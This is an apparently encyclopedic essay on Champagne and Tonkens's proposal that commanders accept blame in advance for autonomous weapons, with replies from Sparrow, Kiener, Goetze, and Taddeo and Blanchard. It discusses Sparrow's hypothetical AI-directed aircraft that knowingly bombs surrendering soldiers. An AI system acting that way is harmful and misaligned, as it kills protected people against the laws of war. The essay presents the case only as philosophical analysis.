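# Responses to Champagne and Tonkens's Proposal That Commanders Accept Blame in Advance for Autonomous Weapons

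## The proposal and the problem it was meant to solve

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers disagree about who should answer for such a weapon when it kills people it should have spared. Some think there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for it.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a person of high rank could become responsible for a robot's future acts by willingly accepting responsibility before its deployment, even without controlling what the robot decides. They called this "blank check" responsibility because the signer cannot know what the check will be used for. Champagne was then at York University in Toronto, and Tonkens was at Monash University in Melbourne. Their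 article appeared online in 2013 and in a journal issue in 2015, so later writers usually date it to 2015.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Champagne and Tonkens were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine acts with full knowledge of the situation, without any targeting error or confusion about its orders. It even has reasons of a sort, perhaps that guarding prisoners would have been too burdensome or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

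Just war theory includes rules for conduct during war (*jus in bello*), and Sparrow holds that these rules can be met only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths. He argues that an army that ignores this condition treats its enemies like vermin, leaves grieving relatives with no one to tell them why their people died, and makes war crimes impossible to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that war produces some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that would typically produce such deaths.

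He then looks for someone to blame. The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. And if the weapon learns from experience, it will eventually make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

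The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, and Sparrow reports that the armed forces prefer this answer. If an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who decided to fire is still responsible. Sparrow thinks the same may be true of autonomous weapons, as long as "autonomous" only means "hard to predict". The comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk that the officer will be punished for decisions outside the officer's control. This becomes unfair at some point, though Sparrow does not try to say where.

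The machine is the only remaining candidate for blame. Sparrow holds that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of blame and punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. A court could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. A robot that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person whose death in battle mattered as much as a human soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to act outside their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible.

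Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument depends heavily on the premise that no one else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He concedes in a note that this is an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts.

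Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" before Sparrow's article, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He applied it to learning machines in general, with examples such as an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and strands an executive on the 34th floor. According to Matthias, an operator who switches on a machine that runs as its manual describes ordinarily signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. This is fair because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. When she has less control, she has less responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a commander accept responsibility without having this control.

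### How the blank check works

Champagne and Tonkens grant Sparrow almost everything. They agree that the programmer is not to blame, that blaming an unfeeling robot is pointless, and that simply assigning the blame to a commander is unfair. What they deny is that these are the only options. Their alternative goes as follows:

1. The decision to deploy the robots falls to the highest person in command, such as a president or a general.
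2. She knows that the robots make their own decisions, that they may act immorally, and that nobody can hold the robots themselves responsible.
3. Before deployment she agrees, freely and publicly, to accept responsibility for whatever they do. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who coerced her arguably is.
4. If the robots then commit an atrocity, she faces blame and punishment, which might mean loss of office, a fine or prison. If they do something admirable, she gets the praise.

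If nobody is willing to sign, the robots should not be deployed.

The arrangement requires no causal link between the signer and the atrocity beyond the agreement itself. Champagne and Tonkens compare this link to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating also attaches blame to a person who has no other connection with the harm, but in their view the signer's consent makes the difference. The signer also gets the prestige of high office in return. The most disputed part of the proposal is whether blame can attach to a person who has done nothing wrong. Champagne and Tonkens later replied that an indirect fault, accepted by consent, is enough.

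Champagne and Tonkens support the idea with existing practices. A ship's captain takes the blame for what her officers do, even without a clear causal chain leading back to her, because she accepted that role along with the post. The Nuremberg trials held commanders partly responsible for their troops. In medical research, a patient's informed consent makes it acceptable to expose her to risk, and Champagne and Tonkens say it also transfers at least some responsibility to her. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023) adds everyday cases in which people vouch for friends looking for work, parents for a grown child's mortgage, and lead investigators for their research assistants.

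These precedents show that people take on burdens for what others do, but they are weaker evidence that people can take on *blame* in the same way. A captain can train and discipline her officers, and the officers can be blamed too, whereas the robots in question can be neither controlled nor punished. A parent who guarantees a child's mortgage may end up owing the bank money, but few people would say that the parent did wrong when the child stopped paying.

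The other argument for the proposal is deterrence. A commander who knows that she will be punished for what the robots do has a strong reason to make sure they behave properly, and to refuse if she is unsure. Champagne and Tonkens summarize Sparrow's advice as a warning not to push the button because senseless violence might follow, and their own version adds that "if it does, you will be held responsible and punished". They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since a general refusal might be enough to halt development. They did not run such a survey, so the deterrent effect remains a prediction. They acknowledge that it assumes commanders respond rationally to the threat of punishment. In 2023 they also conceded that powerful officials and business people, whom they expect to be the ones signing, escape punishment more often than ordinary people do.

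### What it covers

Despite its broad title, the proposal covers only robots that set their own ends, rather than just finding the means to ends someone else has given them, and that cannot feel pleasure or pain. A robot that could suffer could itself be punished, and the people who programmed or activated a less autonomous robot would be responsible in the ordinary way. Champagne and Tonkens say that no military robot in existence when they wrote raised the problem, because none was autonomous enough. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in the usual sense, selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention, and still fall outside the proposal.

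The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested building weapons with a "responsibility advisor" that tells commanders what they are answerable for, and others had proposed programming robots with a slave morality. Champagne and Tonkens reply that such measures avoid the problem by making the robot less autonomous. They also think reprogramming a robot after an atrocity does not help, because the original act still goes unpunished.

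Champagne and Tonkens claim only that if an army deploys autonomous weapons, someone can take responsibility for them beforehand. They do not recommend using these weapons, and their claim is compatible with never deploying them. But it means Sparrow's argument is no longer enough to justify a prohibition, because a fair target of blame would be available whenever a willing person had signed.

### Free consent, or a condition of the job?

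Champagne and Tonkens make accepting blame for the robots a "nonnegotiable condition for accepting the position of authority", yet on the same page they say the signer must enter the contract only through "informed, unforced, consent". Later critics have exploited the tension between these requirements.

The two statements are compatible up to a point. Nobody has to become a general, and many jobs come with duties that are not negotiable. Champagne and Tonkens also say that an officer would not have to be willing to use the robots to hold the office, so an officer could take the post and never deploy them. In 2023 they similarly write that a person who accepts a job with well-defined duties also accepts those duties, which may include answering for a robot.

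This works best for someone who is choosing whether to apply. It works less well for an officer who already has twenty years of service when the condition is introduced and must now sign or give up the promotion. She is not coerced as she would be by a threat, but her consent is less free than that of a research volunteer, who should be able to refuse without losing anything.

The timing of the officer's consent also matters. If she consents when she takes office, she may be agreeing to answer for machines that do not exist yet, so it is hard to call her consent informed. If she consents when she decides to deploy a particular robot, she knows much more and can still refuse, but her acceptance is no longer a condition of the office. The 2013 article contains both versions. The 2023 article is closer to the second, since the person who vouches for the robot is the one who activates it. The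 second version seems better, though it does not help a subordinate whose superiors order her to activate the robot. For such cases, the 2013 article suggests that soldiers could formally record whether they are willing to use the robots and to accept part of the responsibility.

### Sparrow's earlier answer, and his later work

Sparrow had considered something close to this in 2007. He wrote that, with ordinary weapons that sometimes kill the wrong people, "we simply insist" that those who use them be held responsible, even for unintended deaths. He then rejected holding commanders responsible in the same way for weapons that choose their own targets. When Champagne and Tonkens quote the sentence, they replace "them" with "the robotic weapons", although Sparrow was referring to the ordinary weapons. The error matters little, because Sparrow does go on to discuss commanders' responsibility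 for robotic weapons.

Champagne and Tonkens say their proposal differs from the view Sparrow rejects because the commander willingly assigns responsibility to herself ahead of time, rather than having other people impose it on her. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, since the officer in the view Sparrow discusses already accepts a risk when she sends the weapon into action. The blank check adds an explicit and public acceptance of *blame*. It gives her no more control over the robot, and her lack of control was Sparrow's reason for calling the arrangement unfair. Champagne and Tonkens say at one point that their account eliminates the risk he identified, but their description a page later, that a consenting person can take that risk, is the accurate one.

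Some of Sparrow's wording supports Champagne and Tonkens's proposal more than they notice. He writes that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone should "accept responsibility" for their deaths or be capable of being held responsible. A commander who signs an agreement to accept blame in advance would seem to meet the first of these alternatives.

Sparrow does not appear to have replied to the proposal in print. Even *Robots and Respect*, his long 2016 article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, does not cite the blank check article, though he thanks Tonkens there for comments on a draft. He calls his earlier argument about responsibility "controversial" and suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he now uses. His new case for a ban rests mainly on respect. He argues that even if a robot is only the means by which an officer kills, sending a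 machine to do it expresses a profound disrespect for the enemy's humanity, as shared social conventions and widespread public revulsion indicate. A blank check would not meet that objection, because it supplies someone to punish afterwards but does not change how the enemy is killed.

In 2023 Champagne and Tonkens extended the proposal from weapons to all autonomous robots, including civilian ones. Under this version, nobody could rightly activate such a robot without first publicly vouching for it. They also gave the proposal a more technical name, "self-initiated prospective moral answerability", but it still means that the person who vouches will face blame and punishment if the robot does harm.

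## Can a person become blameworthy by agreeing to it?

Champagne and Tonkens's proposal works only if commanders can make themselves blameworthy just by agreeing to accept blame. People can change permissions and obligations in a similar way. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon permission to perform it, and someone who promises to help a friend move house takes on a duty to turn up. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power.

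In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreeing to it. Kiener accepts, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and agrees with Champagne and Tonkens that people can take on responsibility by declaring it. But Kiener thinks this only makes them answerable, meaning obliged to explain and respond to those harmed. Kiener presents the case against accepting blame in advance as two dilemmas, one about blame and punishment generally and one about strict liability, which is legal liability that requires no proof of fault.

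### Blame without fault

The first dilemma starts from the claim that blame is appropriate only for someone who is at fault. Kiener defines fault as harmful or wrongful conduct that is neither justified nor excused, so taking a risk that turns out badly is not enough. A commander may have been justified in deploying the weapon because it was the best option available, or she may be excused because she did not know something crucial, through no failing of her own. Kiener compares her to the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite driving with complete care.

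A commander cannot make blame fitting by agreeing to it in advance. Blame fits her only if she is at fault, and then it would fit without the agreement. Kiener adds that people likewise cannot make it fitting to hate them by announcing that they deserve it.

Philosophers disagree about what blame is, so Kiener checks the claim against the main theories. On cognitive theories, blaming someone means making a negative moral judgment about her or her conduct, and if she did nothing wrong, there is nothing to judge negatively. Emotional theories identify blame with feelings such as resentment and anger, which are inappropriate towards a faultless person, though sadness about what happened may be appropriate. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, which Kiener classes as conative, blaming someone means recognising that she has damaged a relationship, and it may lead the blamer to stop regarding her as a friend.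 Without a fault, the blamer has no reason to do this. Kiener concludes that all these theories need fault to distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment.

The same goes for punishment. Kiener relies on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a criminal conviction condemns the offender and that the sentence communicates this condemnation. This is partly how punishment differs from other burdens a state imposes, such as taxes. A court that imprisoned a faultless commander would therefore be condemning her without grounds.

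Kiener still thinks commanders can be blamed in many cases, and agrees with Marcus Schulzke that they are to blame if they send out autonomous weapons with badly drafted rules of engagement or fail to make sure the weapons are safe. But these commanders are at least negligent, so they would be to blame whether or not they had signed anything.

### Two commanders, one agreement

Suppose General Hale and General Ortiz sign the same blank check. Hale has read test reports in which her weapon fired on people with their hands up, and she deploys it anyway because she wants a quick victory. Ortiz spends a year on independent trials, finds no such failure, keeps the weapon away from civilians and has a good military reason to use it. Both weapons then bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender.

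Kiener would say that Hale is to blame because she knew of the danger and ignored it, and that she would be just as blameworthy if she had refused to sign. On this view, Ortiz is not to blame, even though she signed. Champagne and Tonkens would say that both are liable to blame and punishment because both vouched for their weapons. They could add that Hale deserves more blame for being reckless. But they cannot excuse Ortiz without giving up the proposal, which is meant for cases where the commander was careful and no one would otherwise be to blame.

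### Is an indirect fault enough?

Champagne and Tonkens replied to Kiener in 2023. They acknowledge that their view departs from "mainstream intuitions" about blame, but maintain that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do". The fault is indirect because the commander vouches for the robot but does not choose the killing. Under their proposal, nobody may switch the robot on until someone has vouched for it, so if she had not done so, it would have stayed off and the soldiers would still be alive.

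This connects Ortiz to the deaths but does not show that she did anything wrong. The lorry driver's decision to go to work was also necessary for the child's death. Champagne and Tonkens point out that the robot's financiers and engineers were necessary too, and they single out the person who vouches because she completes the chain. They treat Kiener's objection mainly as a demand for a causal link between the commander and the harm. But Kiener is asking what the commander did wrong, and the lorry driver's case shows that a person can cause a death without doing anything wrong.

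The signature is also necessary only as long as people obey the rule, since a person could press the button and activate the robot without signing. Champagne and Tonkens call this an irresponsible "press and run". Yet they also write that only people who made themselves answerable beforehand can rightly be blamed, which would mean that someone who breaks the rule deserves less blame than Ortiz. If they allow that the rule-breaker is to blame for the deaths as well, then blame depends on the activation and the signature is not needed.

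Their opening thought experiment has a similar problem. In the first version, a mob blames you for a killing spree by a robot you had nothing to do with. In the second, you publicly vouched for the robot and then switched it on, and Champagne and Tonkens say that the blame now seems far more justified. It probably does, but the second version adds both the vouching and the switching on. To find out whether vouching matters, they would need to compare two people who both switched on a robot, only one of whom had vouched for it.

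Their appeal to promising helps them more. They say that a person who vouches for a robot promises a happy outcome rather than just hoping for one. Breaking a promise is ordinarily wrong, and without the promise there would be nothing to break, so this fault would depend on the agreement. But if Ortiz promised to do everything she could to make the weapon behave, she kept her word. If she promised that the weapon would behave, she guaranteed something outside her control. A builder who guarantees a finishing date and then loses a month to floods may owe the client money and an apology, but few people would say that the builder had behaved badly.

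Perhaps Ortiz should never have made such a promise. Champagne and Tonkens reply to this objection that vouching is needed precisely because nobody can be certain of a good outcome. But if the promise was rash, she was at fault as soon as she made it, and would have been equally at fault if the weapon had behaved perfectly. Making a rash promise is also a much smaller wrong than massacring prisoners.

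They also argue that anyone who activates an autonomous robot should know that it could cause harm, even though no one can know that it will. They call this risk a "known unknown" and contrast it with an accident that no one could have foreseen. A person who ignores a known unknown may be negligent or reckless, so someone who vouches for a robot might deserve "quite a bit of blame" if it causes a new type of harm.

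Recklessness is a fault, but it does not depend on the agreement. If it is always reckless to activate a machine that might kill the wrong people, Hale and Ortiz were both reckless and would have been even if they had not signed. If careful testing and a good enough reason can make the risk acceptable, Ortiz was not reckless. Her knowledge of the risk does not make her blameworthy, just as a surgeon is not to blame for a death merely because she knew the operation was dangerous. By appealing to recklessness, Champagne and Tonkens in effect concede that the blame comes from knowingly activating a risky machine rather than from the agreement.

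The agreement could still be useful. It would show that the commander knew about the risk, so she could not plead ignorance, and everyone would know whom to approach when something went wrong. It might also give her new duties, such as monitoring the weapon, and neglecting those would be a real fault. Kiener could accept all of this, but none of it makes Ortiz blameworthy.

### Could she accept strict liability instead?

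In a strict liability offense, the prosecution must prove that the defendant did the prohibited thing, but not that she was blameworthy. Kiener therefore considers whether Champagne and Tonkens could drop the claim about moral blame and say only that the commander accepts strict criminal liability.

Kiener first gives three reasons why strict liability would be unsuitable if the law simply imposed it on her:

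- Strict liability offenses are normally minor ones that help society to run smoothly. Shooting soldiers who are surrendering is a war crime.
- Most of these offenses carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for killing innocent people carries a great deal.
- The law normally places the costs of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it. A commander may gain some prestige, but she uses the weapons to protect her soldiers and serve her country, so she is not the main beneficiary.

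The third reason is weaker against the 2023 version of the proposal, which also covers civilian robots, because a business owner who activates robots for profit may well be the main beneficiary. The other two reasons depend partly on how the law currently uses strict liability, and Champagne and Tonkens could reply that autonomous robots call for a new use. They would then have to explain why it is fair to brand someone a war criminal without proving that she did anything wrong.

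Champagne and Tonkens would presumably say that the commander is to blame because she agreed to be. Kiener grants that this helps, since a burden is less unfair if a person can decline it, but thinks the choice gives her too little control. On Kiener's reading, she chooses only once, when she takes the post, and cannot foresee then what harm she will be liable for. People who enter any line of work with strict liability have a similar choice, so her agreement adds little to what the law already offers them.

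The arrangement would be fairer if the commander could decide, while in command, whether to accept liability. But she might then refuse, leaving nobody to hold liable for the harm. This is the second dilemma for Champagne and Tonkens, who have to restrict her discretion to close the gap but expand it to treat her fairly.

Champagne and Tonkens do not discuss the second dilemma in their 2023 paper, but they have a good answer to part of it. If a commander refuses to vouch, the robot stays switched off, so she can have as much discretion as she likes without reopening the gap, as long as the army does not activate the robot anyway. Keeping the robot off when she refuses was already part of the original proposal, and Kiener does not take it into account.

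The rest of the dilemma remains unanswered. Even if Ortiz could decide separately about each deployment, she could not foresee what she would be liable for. Champagne and Tonkens accept that she might have to answer for kinds of harm nobody had thought of, and say that this is "simply part of the bargain". Her freedom to refuse also does not address the gravity of the crime or the stigma of the conviction.

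### Answering for harm without being blamed

Kiener proposes that people take answerability instead. Someone who is answerable has a moral obligation to explain the incident to those with the standing to ask. She may also have to apologize, check on the people harmed and take precautions against a repetition. Answerability in this sense does not imply blame, although it does in the name Champagne and Tonkens used for their proposal in 2023.

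To show that people can take answerability at will, Kiener draws on David Owens's account of promising. Owens holds that people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. When you accept my promise, you gain this control, because you can insist that I keep the promise or release me from it. I also have an interest in being able to give you this control, since doing so lets me meet your needs and build a relationship with you. Owens holds that we have the power to promise because it serves these interests.

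Kiener argues that people harmed by others have a similar interest in answerability. They want an explanation, but they also want someone to *owe* them one, because this acknowledges that their suffering was more than a natural misfortune. They also want to decide whether to demand the explanation or let the matter go, so that they have an active part in what happens next. If nobody is responsible for the harm a machine causes, only a person who volunteers can satisfy these interests. The volunteer also benefits, because they can comfort the victims and act generously.

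One could object that victims may be just as interested in having someone to blame, so the same reasoning would support the blank check. Kiener replies that the interests on both sides count, and that the person punished is unlikely to share an interest in seeing someone punished. The first dilemma also suggests a more basic difference between blame and a duty to explain. A person can acquire a duty to explain without doing anything wrong, just as she can acquire a duty by promising, but blame has to fit what she did.

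Kiener also offers a contractualist argument, based on Scanlon's idea that moral principles are valid if nobody could reasonably reject them. A principle that lets people take answerability would help victims without forcing anything on anyone, so it is hard to see who could reasonably reject it. Kiener restricts this power to people involved in developing or using the system, to avoid empty or insulting gestures. Their offer is worth more the closer they were to the outcome and the more important their contribution.

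A person signs a blank check before any harm occurs, but can take this kind of responsibility afterwards too, because the victims' interest in an answer is at least as strong then. Ortiz could go to the soldiers' families, explain what tests she had run and why she trusted the weapon, and accept that she owed them this explanation.

Kiener thinks that taking answerability is sometimes a duty, especially when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so, but concedes that people may still fail to come forward. He therefore borrows an idea from Champagne and Tonkens and suggests making answerability a condition of certain posts. This is easier to justify than making blame a condition, because answerability is a much lighter burden. But the condition closes only the gap in answerability, so people who think that justice requires someone to punish will still find a gap.

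Kiener also faces a redundancy problem. If the families need an explanation badly enough, Ortiz may already have a duty to give one and not need to take it on. Kiener replies that wanting someone to have an obligation does not create it. A neighbor may want you to be obliged to paint his house, but you are not. A pressing need for help can sometimes create a duty, but this is rare, and a particular victim usually cannot claim or waive that duty. Such a need also cannot produce a real apology, which Kiener says requires the person apologizing to be responsible.

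Champagne and Tonkens object to people taking responsibility after the harm has occurred. They accept that people can offer to do so but think a just community should turn away these volunteers, whom they call martyrs. They write that a Hollywood celebrity cannot ask to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. They also point out that there may be no volunteers, that an offer made afterwards deters nobody, and that one cannot promise an outcome that is already known.

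The point about the celebrity does not count against Kiener, who limits the power to people involved with the system and does not ask anyone to go to prison. The points about volunteers and deterrence are stronger. Champagne and Tonkens's version guarantees a volunteer before the robot is switched on, and a commander who risks prison has more reason to be careful than one who risks a difficult conversation. But a threat can deter people even when carrying it out would be unjust, so the deterrent effect does not show that Ortiz would deserve her punishment.

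### Responsibility that needs no agreement

Kiener has since gone further, arguing that people can be answerable without having taken anything on. The central idea of Kiener's book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) is strict moral answerability. As Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), people are answerable in this way if they cause a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they took every precaution. The lorry driver meets this condition, so the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened. Once he shows that he drove carefully, they have no grounds to blame him. Strict liability is harsher, because evidence of care does not remove it.

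On this view, Ortiz already owes the families an answer, since she helped cause the deaths and had a duty to guard against them. In the book, Kiener still defends taking responsibility as a normative power, but Ortiz would have less need of it. The power matters more for someone who was involved with the weapon but does not meet the condition for strict answerability.

Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that people can have a duty to take responsibility for harm for which they are not blameworthy, though the paper does not discuss the blank check. In one of Goetze's examples, a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologize and help clean up even if they did nothing wrong, and we would think badly of them if they only scolded the child. Goetze calls this vicarious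 responsibility and explains it by moral entanglement. The parents have shaped the child, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. The more central such a connection is to a person's identity, the stronger that person's reasons to take responsibility.

Goetze applies this to an autonomous drone that kills an innocent child. The engineers who built it, and the military personnel and politicians who authorized its use, may not be to blame, but their choices and intentions contributed to what it did. Goetze holds that they therefore owe it to those harmed to take responsibility, for example by apologizing, offering compensation or explaining what happened. Goetze adds that the engineers should try to prevent similar incidents, or perhaps give up their military contracts. Goetze rejects strict liability as a solution to the responsibility gap because it leaves open how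 we should morally judge the person held liable, including whether to blame her.

These duties come from the part a person played, not from an agreement to accept blame in advance, so a general could not escape them by declining to sign one. Kiener and Goetze can therefore explain why it would be wrong for Ortiz to dismiss the deaths, without saying that she deserves to be punished for them.

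## Does the arrangement produce scapegoats?

A careful commander who goes to prison for a robot's massacre looks a lot like a scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens saw the resemblance from the start, writing in 2013 that their proposal keeps "the noncausal imputation involved in scapegoating while dropping its arbitrariness". The public still blames someone who did not choose the massacre, but it blames the person who volunteered beforehand instead of picking out a prominent person afterwards as a "lightning rod" for its anger.

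Removing the arbitrariness may not be enough to avoid scapegoating. Suppose an executive freely agrees, understanding the terms, to go to prison for any crimes his company's staff commit, in return for a large salary. Most people would still say the company has hired a scapegoat, because the blame has so little to do with anything he did. Champagne and Tonkens can reply that their commander, unlike the executive, decides whether the robots go into action. This reply works only if that decision is what makes her responsible. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who write on the ethics of military technology, argued that the proposal instead bases her responsibility on the office she holds.

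### Responsibility in name only

Taddeo and Blanchard read the blank check as holding senior people responsible simply because of the posts they occupy. They grant that this fits the democratic idea that the privileges of office come with liabilities for things the office-holder may not have caused or foreseen. But they object that it assigns moral responsibility only "nominally", since it selects people more for their role than for their intentions, decisions and actions. They think this risks creating scapegoats, and contrast it with the Nuremberg tribunal's insistence on punishing the individuals who commit the crimes.

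This reading is partly right. Champagne and Tonkens do tie the blame to high office, but only if the signer freely consents. The office alone does not make her blameworthy, since a president who never deploys a robot bears no such blame.

The charge of scapegoating is stronger when one official accepts responsibility for *all* autonomous robots, as the original proposal allows. A president who did so might never hear of the mission on which one of them bombs a surrendering column, and her responsibility for the bombing would be close to nominal. The charge is weaker when a general has studied one robot and accepts responsibility for one mission.

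Champagne and Tonkens answered the charge only briefly in 2023. They said that social practices change, so a community might come to see vouching as a natural ground for blame, and they suggested Germany as a place where the idea could become accepted. But people can get used to unfair practices. A better reply would have been that the signer must consent and that she decides whether to deploy.

### The moral gambit

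Taddeo and Blanchard's own solution is surprisingly similar. They want responsibility for autonomous weapons to be "meaningful", so it must be justified and fair, and the person held responsible must accept it as a judgment on her moral character. Ordinarily, they say, people deserve blame for an outcome if they intended it, helped to cause it, understood its likely effects and had a choice. Unpredictable weapons make the first three conditions hard to meet. An engineer may build a weapon to disable radar stations, but it may then learn behavior that she didn't intend and couldn't have foreseen.

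They reject several other solutions to this problem. Blaming a whole organization assumes that its members share an intention, though they may not know what the others are doing. Passing responsibility up the chain of command assumes that senior officers know enough, though details about the weapon and the battlefield tend not to reach them. Spreading responsibility across everyone who contributed may encourage care, but it does not settle whom to blame.

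They therefore ask people to *accept* responsibility. Someone who designs, develops or uses an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something unforeseen. She does her best to prevent this, hopes that it never happens and agrees beforehand to take responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. It differs from the blank check in several ways:

- Nobody can order a person to take the gambit or attach it to a post, and officers take it only if they have a real choice about using the weapon.
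- Everyone who knowingly takes part in designing, developing or using the weapon takes the gambit. Under the blank check, one person's signature is enough.
- The armed forces have to support the people who take it. Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations, which include buying systems whose workings people can interpret, training decision-makers, keeping records, compensating for mistakes and carrying out ethics audits.
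- It applies to any weapon that can adapt its own behavior and attack without further intervention, even under human supervision. The blank check applies only to robots that set their own ends.

Involving everyone makes it harder to put all the blame on one unlucky person. But Champagne and Tonkens see an advantage in a single signer, because it can be hard to say who is responsible when many people contribute. Taddeo and Blanchard give no rule for dividing the blame, so a junior programmer might not know how much responsibility she has accepted for a general's decision.

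The gambit depends on acceptance as heavily as the blank check does. Taddeo and Blanchard say it would be unfair to ask people to answer for everything an unpredictable weapon might do, but they allow people to volunteer for this. If Kiener is right that agreement cannot make a faultless person blameworthy, it cannot do so under the gambit either. If agreement can make such a person blameworthy, the blank check works too, provided that nobody has to sign to get or keep a job.

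### Gambling with other people's lives

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, which armies use to destroy equipment or to incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. They argue that someone who takes the gambit with a lethal weapon risks other people's lives, and that her willingness to accept the blame does not make this permissible.

The principle of distinction protects civilians from attack at all times, and an army does not respect that protection if it uses a weapon that may unpredictably target them.

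Soldiers are a harder case, because many philosophers think they give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that soldiers give it up only on certain terms: killing them must be militarily necessary, and it must respect the moral equality of combatants, the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same rights in battle whatever the justice of their cause. Taddeo and Blanchard concede that lethal autonomous weapons might be necessary if a country's survival were at stake, but they think such emergencies are rare. As for moral equality, soldiers expect that their enemies will not kill them wantonly or carelessly. They accept that an enemy may kill them on purpose, but not that they may die because someone took a risk on a machine and it went wrong.

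Stray shells already kill soldiers by mistake, and few people think that firing artillery breaks these terms. The argument therefore works only if it is much harder to predict whom an autonomous weapon will attack than whom an ordinary one will. Taddeo and Blanchard accept a limit of this kind, since they condemn lethal weapons only insofar as the weapons choose human targets unpredictably. Non-lethal weapons can also kill by accident. Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to reduce this risk as far as possible, but do not say how much is acceptable.

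This objection is more fundamental than the charge of scapegoating because it concerns what an army owes the people its weapon endangers. General Ortiz, the careful commander from the previous section, can risk her own career, but she cannot consent on behalf of the soldiers her weapon might kill. Champagne and Tonkens could agree, since they do not recommend using such weapons. But in Sparrow's case of the surrendering column, Taddeo and Blanchard would have forbidden the weapon's flight, while accepting blame in advance only provides someone to punish afterward.

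### Five ways to find someone to blame

In their 2023 defense, Champagne and Tonkens sort the possible responses to robot harm by who initiates the arrangement and when:

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person offers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people choose her | Framing | Scapegoat |

A group frames someone when it decides beforehand, without her consent, to blame her for any harm the robot causes. This wrongs her even if the robot never hurts anyone. Champagne and Tonkens mention the word "voluntold" for people whom others have volunteered. A group scapegoats someone when it picks her to blame after the harm, although even an all-knowing detective could find no direct link between her and what the robot did. Champagne and Tonkens also reject martyrs, as the previous section described.

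Champagne and Tonkens add a fifth response, pretense, in which people punish the robot as if it cared. They compare this to Falaise in 1386, where people dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. They find it odd to call this justice, especially if the pig's owner went free, though the spectators may have gone home satisfied. They also ask why we should pretend only in this case. We could "eliminate" illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people were not people, but nobody would think this solved the problem.

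They also consider whether the law makes scapegoats, since legislators impose rules without asking each citizen and courts apply them after the harm. They reply that living under a society's rules does not make a particular person responsible for what a particular robot did. They think only that person's earlier agreement can explain why the blame should fall on her.

The classification distinguishes a signer from a bystander whom a mob seizes, but it settles by definition whether the signer is a scapegoat. If a scapegoat is someone others choose after the harm, a person who signed beforehand cannot be one, and neither can the executive whom the company pays to go to prison. Taddeo and Blanchard ask whether the blame fits what the person decided and did, which does not depend on who proposed the arrangement or when.

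### When a career depends on signing

The classification also treats a person as either willing or unwilling, but many officers would be somewhere in between, signing because refusing would end their careers.

If a threat to an officer's career counts as force, the blame arguably moves to the superior who made it. But if that superior was only applying the promotion rules, it is unclear who is to blame. If such a threat does not count as force, an army can get as many officers to sign as it likes by making signing a condition of promotion. Taddeo and Blanchard forbid attaching the gambit to a role, but an army could formally comply and still promote only the people who take it.

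This problem is smaller at the top of the chain of command, since few people can pressure a president. Champagne and Tonkens expect high-profile people to do the vouching at first, while autonomous robots are rare and expensive. If the robots become cheap, sergeants and captains may well be the ones who switch them on and so have to vouch for them, and they would find it much harder to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens observe that people now tend to blame the nearest human operator when a machine causes harm, and a requirement to sign could turn that habit into official procedure.

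A commander who consents beforehand is not surprised by the blame or chosen for it at random. But consent makes the arrangement fair only if the penalty for refusing is small, which is seldom true in an army. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US defense institute, Filler reports that some critics doubt whether soldiers can meaningfully consent to anything within a military hierarchy. These critics are discussing stimulants and brain implants, but the pressure to accept blame in advance would come from the same superiors.

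### Would anyone punish a general?

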